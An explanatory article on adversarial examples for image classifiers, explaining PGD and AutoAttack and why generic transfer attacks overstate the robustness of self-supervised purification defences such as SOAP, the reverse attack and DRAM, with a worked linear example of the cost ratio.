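# Adaptive attacks on self-supervised defences against adversarial examples

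## Adversarial examples and self-supervised objectives

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong output. The model is usually an image classifier, and a small change in the brightness of each pixel can make it assign a wrong label with high confidence to an image it had classified correctly. Researchers have proposed many defences, and one family relies on self-supervised objectives, which are scores that can be calculated from an image without its label. Some of these defences use the score to repair a suspicious image before classifying it, and others use it to reject the image.

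An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of how the defence works. Defences often look strong until someone tries such an attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that other researchers quickly find fault with most papers that propose a defence, and attributed much of this to the difficulty of testing defences properly.

### The attacker's problem

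*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) credits the discovery of adversarial examples to an earlier paper by Szegedy and others, and explains them using a linear unit. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ to the input of a unit with weights $w$ changes its output by $w^\top \eta$. An attacker who can change each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$ increases the output most by moving every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The output then grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates and $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. For a fixed $\epsilon$, this effect grows with $n$. Even the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark, have 3,072 coordinates each. Goodfellow et al. argue that deep networks are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way.

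For the formal definition, let $F(x)_k$ be the score that a classifier gives to class $k$ for the image $x$, with the highest score deciding the prediction, and let $y$ be the correct label. A perturbation $\delta$ succeeds if

$$\arg\max_k F(x+\delta)_k \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid image, with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1. The middle condition is the perturbation budget, which is part of the threat model (the stated limits on the attacker). Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

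The attacker's goal may be any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or one the attacker chooses (a targeted attack). The attacker's capability depends mostly on the norm and on $\epsilon$. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an L-infinity budget lets the attacker alter every pixel slightly. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) mainly uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, or eight brightness levels out of 255, and in one case also an L2 budget of 0.5. These budgets allow different changes, so a robustness figure means very little without its norm and budget. Changing all 3,072 coordinates by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, well over the L2 budget, while an attacker with the L2 budget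 can concentrate nearly all of it on a few pixels and change those by far more than eight levels.

Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not keep their changes within a bound on either norm. They argue that such bounds are still worth studying because a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too.

The usual assumption is that the attacker knows the model, its parameters and the defence, which is called the white-box setting. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. For defences that run a computation at test time, Croce and colleagues give the attacker the details of that computation and the parameters of any auxiliary network, and withhold only the state of the random number generator.

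### Robust accuracy, and why a weak attack overstates it

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack, where "under attack" means under the worst perturbation that the threat model allows:

$$\mathrm{RA}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_k F(x+\delta)_k = y\}\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, an image counts only if the prediction is correct for every allowed $\delta$.

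For networks of practical size, computing that minimum exactly is usually intractable. An evaluator runs an attack instead, which returns one perturbation $\hat\delta$ for each image, and counts how many predictions survive. A minimum is never larger than the value at any particular point, so

$$\mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_k F(x+\hat\delta)_k = y\} \;\ge\; \min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_k F(x+\delta)_k = y\},$$

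and averaging over the test set gives a measured accuracy that is at least the true one. The error only ever runs in the defender's favour. If the search stops too early, or follows a gradient that leads nowhere, some images pass as robust that are not.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain that an attack gives an upper bound on robustness and a mathematical proof gives a lower bound. The upper bound can be far from the true robustness, as their tests of defensive distillation show. This defence, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner wrote three new attacks that searched more effectively and, against the same defence, found adversarial examples for 100% of the images.

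### Projected gradient descent and the standard attacks

An attacker cannot maximise the indicator function by gradient ascent, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The usual substitute is the classification loss $\mathcal{L}_c$, most often the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* for projected gradient descent (PGD) as the standard way to maximise this loss. Under an L-infinity budget, PGD works as follows.

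1. Start from the original image $x$, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_c$ with respect to the pixels, holding the network's parameters fixed.
3. Move every pixel by a step $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of its gradient, so that the loss goes up.
4. Project back into the allowed set, which here means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and then to the range from 0 to 1.
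5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and if time allows run the whole procedure again from other random starts.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_c(F(x^t), y))\big).$$

Projected gradient descent increases the loss by descending on its negative. Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, tested their CIFAR-10 defence against this attack with 20 steps of 2/255 under a budget of 8/255. The attack can reach the edge of the budget in four steps, and it uses the other sixteen to keep searching within it.

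The other standard attacks are variations on this search. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works by minimising the size of $\delta$ plus a constant times the amount by which the target class's score falls below the highest score of any other class. Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that begins with a step of $2\epsilon$ and halves it whenever progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far. AutoAttack runs two forms of APGD with different losses, the gradient-based attack FAB, and the gradient-free Square Attack. It counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

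APGD and AutoAttack come from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, who had seen plain PGD fail for dull numerical reasons. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_c = (-1+p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i ,$$

where the $z_i$ are the logits, the raw class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. When a network is extremely confident, $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, and the gradient rounds to zero. In one published CIFAR-10 model this happened at almost every coordinate, so PGD went nowhere and the model looked robust. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the predictions, was enough to make the attack work. One of AutoAttack's losses is for this reason insensitive to the scale of the logits.

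Across more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 of them. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. Croce and colleagues point out that AutoAttack targets fixed networks, which matters here because a defence that runs its own optimisation at test time can keep it from working properly.

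Adversarial training uses PGD to find perturbations that raise the loss on each batch of images, then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. This approximates $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}_c(F_\theta(x+\delta), y)]$. Many self-supervised defences start from a network trained this way, so the useful baseline for them is the robust accuracy of that network without the defence, known as the static model.

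### Self-supervised objectives

Self-supervised learning trains a network on a task whose correct answer comes from the data itself, so nobody has to label anything. For instance, a programmer can rotate a photograph by a known angle and train the network to predict that angle. Such tasks became popular as a way to learn useful features from unlabelled images. They also appeal to designers of defences, because the loss can be computed for any image, including one that arrives at test time from an unknown sender.

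The classifier consists of an encoder $f$, which turns an image into a vector of features, and a head $g$, which turns the features into class scores, so that $F(x) = g(f(x))$. Another component, $h$, takes the same features as input and performs the self-supervised task. Shi and colleagues train all three together on the sum of the classification loss and a weighted self-supervised loss. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021) leaves an existing classifier unchanged and trains a small two-layer network on its features, using only clean images.

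**Contrastive loss.** The version that Mao and colleagues use has the form commonly known as InfoNCE:

$$\mathcal{L}_s(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[ y^{(s)}_{ij} \log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(z_i, z_k)/\tau)} \right].$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the feature vectors of two augmented views, which are randomly cropped and recoloured copies of images. The indicator $y^{(s)}_{ij}$ is 1 if both views come from $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $\cos$ is cosine similarity. The index $k$ runs over the views in the comparison, including views of other images, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss is low when views of $x$ resemble each other and differ from views of other images. It therefore depends on the other images and the random crops as well as on $x$, so it is slightly noisy.

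**Reconstruction loss.** Here $h$ is a decoder that tries to rebuild the image from its features:

$$\mathcal{L}_s(x) = \|x - h(f(x+\eta))\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\eta$ is random Gaussian noise added to the input. Shi and colleagues add the noise in training and leave it out at test time.

**Rotation prediction.** The program makes four copies of the image, rotated by the angles in $\Omega = \{0^\circ, 90^\circ, 180^\circ, 270^\circ\}$, and $h$ guesses the angle of each:

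$$\mathcal{L}_s(x) = -\sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \log h(f(x_\omega))_\omega ,$$

where $x_\omega$ is the copy rotated by $\omega$ and $h(\cdot)_\omega$ is the probability that $h$ gives to that angle.

**Label consistency.** Two augmented versions of an image, $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$, should receive the same class scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_s(x) = \|g(f(a_1(x))) - g(f(a_2(x)))\|_2^2 .$$

This loss uses the classifier's own head $g$ in place of $h$, so it needs no extra component. It compares two predictions with each other, not with the true label.

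Not every loss suits every kind of image. Shi and colleagues did not use rotation prediction on handwritten digits, because 0, 1 and 8 look much the same upside down and a 6 turns into a 9. They used reconstruction only for the digits, because photographs are harder to rebuild. The correct class $y$ appears in none of the four formulas, so a defender can evaluate them without knowing it. For the same reason, a low value does not by itself establish that the predicted class is right.

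### Where the loss enters a defence

Some researchers use a self-supervised loss only during training. Shi and colleagues report that Hendrycks and co-authors found that adding a rotation-prediction task to adversarial training improved robustness. The trained network is static, so PGD or AutoAttack can target it directly.

Purification uses the loss at test time, to change the input. Given an image $x$ that may or may not carry an attack, the defence searches for a correction $r$ within a budget $\epsilon_v$ of its own,

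$$r^* = \arg\min_{\|r\| \le \epsilon_v} \mathcal{L}_s(x + r),$$

and then classifies $x + r^*$. The search is PGD with the sign reversed and the loss exchanged: it goes down the self-supervised loss where the attacker went up the classification loss.

A detector leaves the image unchanged and rejects it if $\mathcal{L}_s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. To evade it, an attacker needs a perturbation that changes the predicted class and keeps the score below $t$. Any threshold also rejects some clean images, so Carlini and colleagues advise plotting how clean accuracy falls as $t$ decreases.

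Purification and detection both depend on the premise that an attack on the classifier also disturbs the self-supervised loss. Shi and colleagues state that a large self-supervised loss often goes with a large classification loss, since both tasks use the same features and the attack shifts them. Mao and colleagues plotted the contrastive loss for natural and attacked images and found that it was higher for the attacked images.

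The observation seems sound, but it comes from attackers who raised only $\mathcal{L}_c$ and had no reason to keep the self-supervised loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ low. The plots therefore don't show whether the same budget also contains perturbations that change the class without raising $\mathcal{L}_s$. Purification also requires that lowering $\mathcal{L}_s$ restores the correct class. Both papers went on to test attackers who took $\mathcal{L}_s$ into account, and both reported that the defence held.

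### Generic, transfer and adaptive attacks

The value of such a report depends on what the attacker knew and how they used it. A generic attack takes no account of the defence. A common example is PGD or AutoAttack, run with its usual settings on the static model.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on one model and tries it on another. This works surprisingly often. Goodfellow and colleagues note that models with different architectures and training data often misclassify the same adversarial example. An evaluator who attacks the static model and then feeds the resulting images to the defended system is running a transfer attack. The attack is also generic, because the evaluator did not design the perturbation to survive the purification step.

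Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one that is constructed after the defence has been completely specified, uses knowledge of that defence, and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defender changes the defence after seeing the attack, the evaluation needs a new attack that takes the change into account. Because only the threat model restricts the attacker, Athalye and colleagues see no point in imposing an artificial limit of, say, fewer than several thousand iterations. Against a self-supervised defence, an adaptive attacker might add $\mathcal{L}_s$ to the PGD objective, or might attack the output of the whole system, including purification, with techniques such as BPDA for steps that lack usable gradients and EoT for random steps.

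Carlini and colleagues consider a test against non-adaptive attacks necessary but "of very limited utility", and they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Claims of robustness to adaptive attacks can also be wrong. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference, all presented as robust to adaptive white-box attackers. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. By working around those gradients, the researchers broke six of these defences completely and one partially.

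## How self-supervised purification works

Purification looks for a small change to an image that lowers its self-supervised loss, then classifies the changed image. Shi and colleagues built SOAP (Self-supervised Online Adversarial Purification) by training a classifier and a self-supervised task together. Mao and colleagues added their defence, the reverse attack, to classifiers that other researchers had already trained. Tsai, Chao and colleagues proposed DRAM in *Test-time Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2023). DRAM gets its loss from a separate network that takes no part in classification. All three papers reported gains in robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues later attacked SOAP and the reverse attack as complete systems, and found that SOAP kept almost none of its robustness and that the reverse attack left its classifier slightly easier to fool.

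### Training the network that computes the loss

SOAP's training objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_c(g(f(x)), y) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_s(x),$$

where $\theta$ covers the parameters of the encoder $f$, the classification head $g$ and the self-supervised component $h$. The weight $\alpha$ is 100 for reconstruction on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.5 for rotation prediction and 1 for label consistency.

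The training images carry random noise but no adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-10 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 brightness levels, which is about three times the attacker's limit of eight. Skipping the search for adversarial examples makes training much faster than adversarial training with PGD. It also leaves the static model with practically no robustness against PGD, so nearly all of SOAP's robustness comes from the repair.

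The reverse attack's two-layer network takes as input the features the classifier computes just before its class scores. For CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues trained this network for 200 epochs with a temperature of 0.2. They left blurring out of the random augmentations because it biased the repair towards over-smooth corrections. The classifiers in their main experiments were all adversarially trained, so the repair there adds to robustness the static model already has.

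DRAM's loss comes from a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in missing parts of an image. The program divides the image into patches and hides some of them at random. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a decoder predicts the hidden ones. Let $b$ be a mask with the value 1 at each visible pixel and 0 at each hidden one, and let $M(b \odot x)$ be the network's reconstruction, where $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The loss is

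$$\mathcal{L}_s(x) = \| (1-b) \odot (x - M(b \odot x)) \|^2 .$$

The reconstruction loss is low when the network can predict the hidden patches well from the visible ones. Tsai and colleagues trained the autoencoder on about a million clean photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. They argue that contrastive learning and rotation prediction teach a network to discard much of the detail in an image, which makes those losses less sensitive to an attack. Filling in patches requires the network to keep more of that detail.

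Using a masked autoencoder changes the reasoning behind the defence, because the autoencoder shares no features with the ResNet50 classifiers that Tsai and colleagues defended. The autoencoder's loss can rise only if the perturbation makes the pixels harder to predict.

### Repairing an image at test time

SOAP starts from a correction of $r = 0$ and takes five steps of size $\gamma$, each in the direction that lowers the self-supervised loss:

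$$r \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon_v,\, \epsilon_v]}\big(r - \gamma\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_s(x + r))\big).$$

After each step, the program also clips $x + r$ to the valid range of pixel values. The network's parameters stay the same throughout. On CIFAR-10, $\gamma$ is 4/255, so five steps can move a pixel by up to 20/255, which is more than enough to undo an attack of 8/255.

A few large steps worked better than many small ones. Shi and colleagues suggest that a search with small steps can get stuck in a local minimum close to the attacked image. Large steps leave some noise behind, but the network tolerates it because it was trained on noisy images.

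With label consistency, the two views at test time are the image itself and a flipped and cropped copy. Using the whole image as one view lets the search correct every pixel, including any that the crop removes from the copy. The flip and the crop keep the views different enough for the comparison to be useful.

The defender does not know the attacker's budget, so Shi and colleagues choose $\epsilon_v$ separately for each image. They run the five-step search with a range of budgets, measure $\mathcal{L}_s$ after each run, and keep the smallest budget that gives the lowest loss. A larger budget allows every correction that a smaller one allows, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise as $\epsilon_v$ grows. Once the budget is large enough to cancel the attack, increasing it further should lower the loss only a little. In plots of the average loss against $\epsilon_v$, the curve flattens slightly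 above the attacker's true budget. Rotation prediction tended to give budgets that were too small, so for the repair Shi and colleagues replaced its cross-entropy loss with a mean squared error.

Trying many budgets takes a lot of computation. Croce and colleagues counted eleven budgets and, for the label-consistency version, 110 forward and backward passes per image, plus one more forward pass to classify the result. In their tests, that version took 518 times as long as the static model. Shi and colleagues had described the added computation per image as practically negligible.

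The reverse attack begins by adding random noise to the image. It then takes 40 gradient steps to lower the contrastive loss, projecting the result back into the allowed region after each step. The loss uses four augmented views of the image and views of other images, called negatives.

Mao and colleagues set the repair budget to $\epsilon_v = 2\epsilon$, or 16/255 against an attack of 8/255. The attacked image is at most $\epsilon$ from the original, so a correction no larger than $\epsilon$ would cancel the attack exactly. The larger budget lets the search reach every image within $\epsilon$ of the original, and also lets it finish as far as $3\epsilon$ away.

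Mao and colleagues describe the negatives as random images from a collection, but Croce and colleagues found that the released code takes them from the other attacked images in the same batch. The defence's predicted class for an image can therefore depend on which other images are in its batch.

DRAM starts from random noise within the repair budget and takes signed gradient steps on the masked autoencoder's loss, clipping the correction as SOAP does. Tsai and colleagues don't report the number of steps or the size of the repair budget, so nobody can reproduce the experiment exactly from the paper. The classifier receives the corrected image, not the autoencoder's reconstruction. This is also true when SOAP uses a reconstruction loss, because it uses the decoder only to compute the gradient for the repair.

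### The reported gains

The table shows results for an L-infinity attack budget of 8/255. "Adversarially trained" refers to the static model, and all accuracies are percentages.

| Defence | Classifier and data | Attack | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP, label consistency | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | None | 86.36 | 84.07 |
| SOAP, label consistency | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 22.81 | 51.02 |
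| SOAP, label consistency | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 0.15 | 51.42 |
| Reverse attack | Adversarially trained Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 50 steps | 62.30 | 64.64 |
| Reverse attack | Adversarially trained Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, 200 steps | 60.90 | 63.83 |
| Reverse attack | Adversarially trained Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 60.22 | 67.79 |
| DRAM | Standard ResNet50, ImageNet | PGD | 0.00 | 21.34 |
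| DRAM | Adversarially trained ResNet50, ImageNet | PGD | 20.38 | 23.21 |

All the attacks in the table are transfer attacks, which the evaluators computed on the classifier without its repair step. Shi and colleagues nevertheless list theirs under white-box attacks. The classifier was the jointly trained network for SOAP, the downloaded Wide-ResNet for the reverse attack, and the ResNet50 listed in each row for DRAM. Mao and colleagues chose this setting because they had concluded from their own adaptive tests that an attacker does best to ignore the defence.

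The setting makes SOAP look better than it should compared with adversarial training. In the same experiments, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 42.11% under PGD and 74.23% on clean images, so SOAP appeared to do better on both. But PGD attacked the adversarially trained network directly, while the attack on SOAP did not account for the repair.

SOAP's robust accuracies under FGSM and PGD also give reason to doubt the evaluation. PGD searches the same budget as FGSM with twenty steps instead of one, so it should do at least as much damage, but FGSM did slightly more. Croce and colleagues point out that this contradicts the standard guidance on evaluating defences. PGD probably fitted its perturbations more closely to the static model, and they survived the repair less well.

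Shi and colleagues also calculated how accurate SOAP would be if an oracle picked the best repair budget for each image. Under PGD, this raised accuracy from 51.42% to 62.29%. For about one image in nine, then, the search had found a correction that restored the right class, but the program chose a different one based on the self-supervised loss. The oracle benefits from having several attempts at each image, some of which will succeed by chance. Even so, the gap shows that minimising $\mathcal{L}_s$ can fail to recover the label even when the attacker does not try to cause this.

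AutoAttack was stronger than Carlini-Wagner against Mao and colleagues' static model but appeared weaker against the defence. Across their six CIFAR-10 classifiers, the repair gained between 6.6 and 9.3 percentage points under AutoAttack, compared with between 1.1 and 3.2 under Carlini-Wagner. Croce and colleagues traced this to the fact that AutoAttack, by default, returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial example. It failed on 60.22% of the images for the model in the table, so at least that share reached the defence unperturbed. Croce and colleagues also note that when AutoAttack succeeds, it does not go on to raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong class, so a small correction may be enough to restore the right one.

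DRAM's results seem to show the same effect. On the adversarially trained ResNet50, the repair gained 8.8 points under AutoAttack but at most 3.6 under seven other attacks. Tsai and colleagues also tried repairing with rotation prediction, which gained 6.6 points under AutoAttack. Under the other seven attacks it gained at most 0.2 points and often lowered accuracy. Most of the AutoAttack gain therefore probably has little to do with which loss the repair uses. For the reverse attack, the rise from 60.90% to 63.83% under Carlini-Wagner is more informative than the gain under AutoAttack.

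SOAP scored 73.95% under its own Carlini-Wagner test, with an L2 budget of 2, possibly for a similar reason. That attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so it tends to stop just past the decision boundary.

Purification helped classifiers trained only on clean images far more than adversarially trained ones. Mao and colleagues applied the reverse attack to a network trained only on clean images, and its robust accuracy rose from zero to 34.4%. Under PGD, DRAM gained 21 points on the standard ResNet50 and fewer than three on the adversarially trained one. Its score on the standard network, 21.34%, is about what the adversarially trained network achieves without repair. Perturbations tuned to a fragile network may easily lose their effect when the repair changes the image. If so, the large gains partly reflect how poorly these attacks transfer.

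**Accuracy on clean images.** The defender cannot tell which images carry an attack, so it must repair all of them. This lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points for the SOAP model in the table. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, clean accuracy fell 13 points, from 74.04% to 61.01%. Mao and colleagues found that clean accuracy often fell as they enlarged the repair budget. Tsai and colleagues' table of repair results covers only attacked images, so it doesn't show how DRAM affects clean accuracy.

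### Evidence that attacks raise the self-supervised loss

All three papers compare the loss before an attack, after it and after the repair. Mao and colleagues plotted histograms of the contrastive loss on a scale from about 2 to 14. The attack raised the loss, and the repair reversed the increase. Shi and colleagues plotted the average self-supervised loss for a fully connected network on handwritten digits and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. PGD on the jointly trained classifier raised this average, and purification brought it down to the level of clean images.

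Tsai and colleagues drew separate histograms for eight attacks on ImageNet images. In all eight, the attack shifted the masked autoencoder's loss well away from its clean distribution, and the repair brought it closer again. They collected the losses batch by batch. If each value is a batch average, clean and attacked images will look easier to separate in the histograms than they are individually, because averaging removes much of the variation between images.

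The shift in contrastive loss caused by the attack is evidence for the premise. The shift back after the repair is much weaker evidence, because the repair is designed to lower that loss and would do so whether or not the image regained its correct class. As a more useful check, Mao and colleagues replaced the repair with random noise and compared the two over a range of budgets. The repair gave a better balance of clean and robust accuracy on all four of their datasets, so the benefit of following the gradient of the contrastive loss did not come only from disturbing the attacked image.

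They also projected the features into two dimensions, where the attack moved an image's features from the correct class towards a wrong one and the repair often moved them back. But the repair reduced the average distance from the clean features by only about 10%. A successful repair seems to move an image back across the decision boundary without recovering most of what the attack changed. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the network mistook an attacked 8 for a 3, but after purification it recognised an 8 again and the decoder's output looked more like one.

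Mao and colleagues support the premise with a theoretical argument as well. They use Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can predict a class $Y$ from given evidence $E$:

$$H(e) + e \log(n-1) \;\ge\; H(Y) - I(Y; E).$$

Here $e$ is the error rate, $n$ is the number of classes, $H(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$, $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the class, and $I(Y;E)$ is the information the evidence carries about the class. More information permits a lower error rate. Mao and colleagues reason that an attack destroys some of the information linking an image's natural structure to its class, and that restoring the correct answer to the self-supervised task, $Y^{(s)}$, recovers some of it. They conclude that the repair raises the upper bound on accuracy.

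A higher upper bound does not mean that the repair gets closer to it. The theorem also assumes that $Y^{(s)}$ carries information about the class beyond what the attacked image already contains, which is nearly the claim in dispute. In the contrastive task, the correct answer only records which views came from the same image. The defender creates that record when making the views, and it is the same whether the image shows a frog or a lorry, so it is hard to see how it could carry any information about the class.

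## How a perturbation can satisfy the objective and still change the class

A self-supervised loss can be low on an image that the classifier gets wrong. Training lowers the loss on clean images of every class, so a low value is as normal for a lorry as for a frog. For the loss to protect a photograph of a frog, every image within the attacker's budget that the classifier calls something else must have an abnormally high loss:

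$$\arg\max_k F(x+\delta)_k \neq y \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{L}_s(x+\delta) > t \qquad \text{for all } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon ,$$

where $t$ is the highest loss that still counts as normal.

Shi and colleagues infer that images with a small self-supervised loss should be easier to classify, because large self-supervised losses are linked to large classification losses. This does not follow, because an image can have a small self-supervised loss and still be misclassified without contradicting that link. For example, the label-consistency loss is zero if both views of the frog receive identical scores, even when those scores give 99% to "lorry".

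Each self-supervised loss restricts some directions of change, but the classifier's output can depend on others. The attacker's gain from this depends on how much the restricted directions overlap with those that affect the classifier's output.

### A reconstruction example

The numbers in this example are invented. An autoencoder reconstructs a three-coordinate input $x$ as $(x_1, x_2, 0)$, so the reconstruction loss is $x_3^2$. Purification sets $x_3$ to zero, which removes the loss. The classifier predicts the sign of $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_3$. The clean input is $(0.5, 0, 0)$, which has a score of 0.3 and a positive label.

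The weight vector $w = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ has length 1. Without purification, the shortest path to the decision boundary is in the direction $-w$, and the label changes beyond an L2 distance of 0.3. At that distance, $x_3$ has reached $-0.24$ and the reconstruction loss has risen from 0 to 0.058. An evaluator who plotted the loss before and after this attack would see the increase that the defence is supposed to exploit.

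Suppose the attacker keeps following the classifier's gradient but purification is now in place. After a step of length $s$ against $w$, the first coordinate is $0.5 - 0.6s$. Purification discards the change in $x_3$, which leaves a score of

$$0.6\,(0.5 - 0.6s) = 0.3 - 0.36s .$$

The label stays correct until $s$ reaches 0.833. On this test, the defence has almost tripled the perturbation that the attacker needs.

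An attacker who knows about the purification would move along $x_1$ alone. The purified score is then $0.6(0.5 - s)$, which reaches zero at $s = 0.5$. The third coordinate never changes, so the reconstruction loss stays at zero and the purifier has nothing to correct. The defence still helps, since 0.5 is more than 0.3. But for any budget between 0.5 and 0.833, this input would pass the generic test even though it is not robust.

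The gap also depends on the norm. An L-infinity budget limits each coordinate separately, so an unhelpful change to $x_3$ doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change $x_1$. The table gives the budget above which each attack changes the label.

| Model and attack | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, following the classifier's gradient | 0.300 | 0.214 |
| Purified, following the classifier's gradient | 0.833 | 0.500 |
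| Purified, moving along $x_1$ | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The generic attack matches the informed one in the L-infinity column only because the autoencoder discards a single coordinate. When it discards a mixture of many pixels, the best sign for a pixel can depend on whether the input is purified, and the informed attack is stronger again.

### The cost ratio

The same calculation works for any linear classifier behind a purifier that projects its input onto a subspace. Let $P$ be the orthogonal projection and $w^\top x + b$ the score. Take a clean input that already lies in the subspace, so that $Px = x$, and let $m > 0$ be its score. After purification, the score of the perturbed input is

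$$w^\top P(x + \delta) + b = m + (Pw)^\top \delta .$$

This is the score of an ordinary linear classifier whose weights are $Pw$ instead of $w$. The smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary of a linear classifier is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. The three distances are therefore

$$d_{\text{undefended}} = \frac{m}{\|w\|}, \qquad d_{\text{adaptive}} = \frac{m}{\|Pw\|}, \qquad d_{\text{generic}} = \frac{m\,\|w\|}{\|Pw\|^2} .$$

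The last follows because a unit step against $w$ lowers the purified score by $w^\top P w / \|w\| = \|Pw\|^2 / \|w\|$. Dividing by the undefended distance gives the true gain from purification, or the cost ratio:

$$\frac{d_{\text{adaptive}}}{d_{\text{undefended}}} = \frac{\|w\|}{\|Pw\|} .$$

The apparent gain under a generic attack is the square of the cost ratio. In the example, the cost ratio is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so the apparent gain is about 2.78.

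If $w$ already lies in the retained subspace, then $Pw = w$, all three distances are equal, and purification does not improve robustness. The ratio is large when most of $w$ lies outside the subspace, that is, when the classifier puts most of its weight on directions in which clean inputs do not vary. A defender with such a classifier could simply replace $w$ with $Pw$. Every clean prediction would stay the same, and the classifier would be as robust as the purified system without any extra computation at test time.

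In a deep network, the gradient of the score replaces $w$. Both this gradient and the directions that the loss restricts change from image to image, so the ratio is only a local guide. Purification by gradient descent is also not an exact projection.

### Projection defences on handwritten digits

Real defences of this linear kind show a similar gap. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017), Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. They kept the first 80 of 784 components of handwritten digits and retrained a linear classifier on the reduced data. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 91.52% to 90.64%.

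At an L2 budget of 0.5, attacks on the original classifier succeeded for about 99% of the digits. With the defence in place, the same perturbations succeeded for 2%, while the optimal attack on the defended classifier, which follows the projected weights, succeeded for 19.75%. Bhagoji and colleagues also measured how large a perturbation had to be to cause errors on 60% of the digits. The defence increased this size 25-fold for the uninformed attacker and 6-fold for the informed one. The squared relation should not hold exactly here, because retraining changed the weights and there were ten classes, but the exaggeration is roughly as large as the relation predicts.

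Their explanation for the real part of the gain fits the cost ratio. A component that varies little from digit to digit can influence the prediction only if its weight is large, and a large weight lets an attacker produce a large effect with a small change. They plotted the weights of the undefended classifier and found many of the large ones on low-variance components. Removing those components took little information from the classifier but made it much harder to attack.

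The benefit depended on the network. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reimplemented the defence with a small fully connected network and attacked it directly. Keeping 25 components made this network nearly three times as hard to fool as keeping all 784, but an ordinary undefended convolutional network was still more accurate and more robust. They then projected the digits onto the leading components, converted them back into images and trained a convolutional network on those. It was no more robust than the undefended one, as one would expect if the convolutional network already depended mainly on the leading components, which Carlini and Wagner did not measure.

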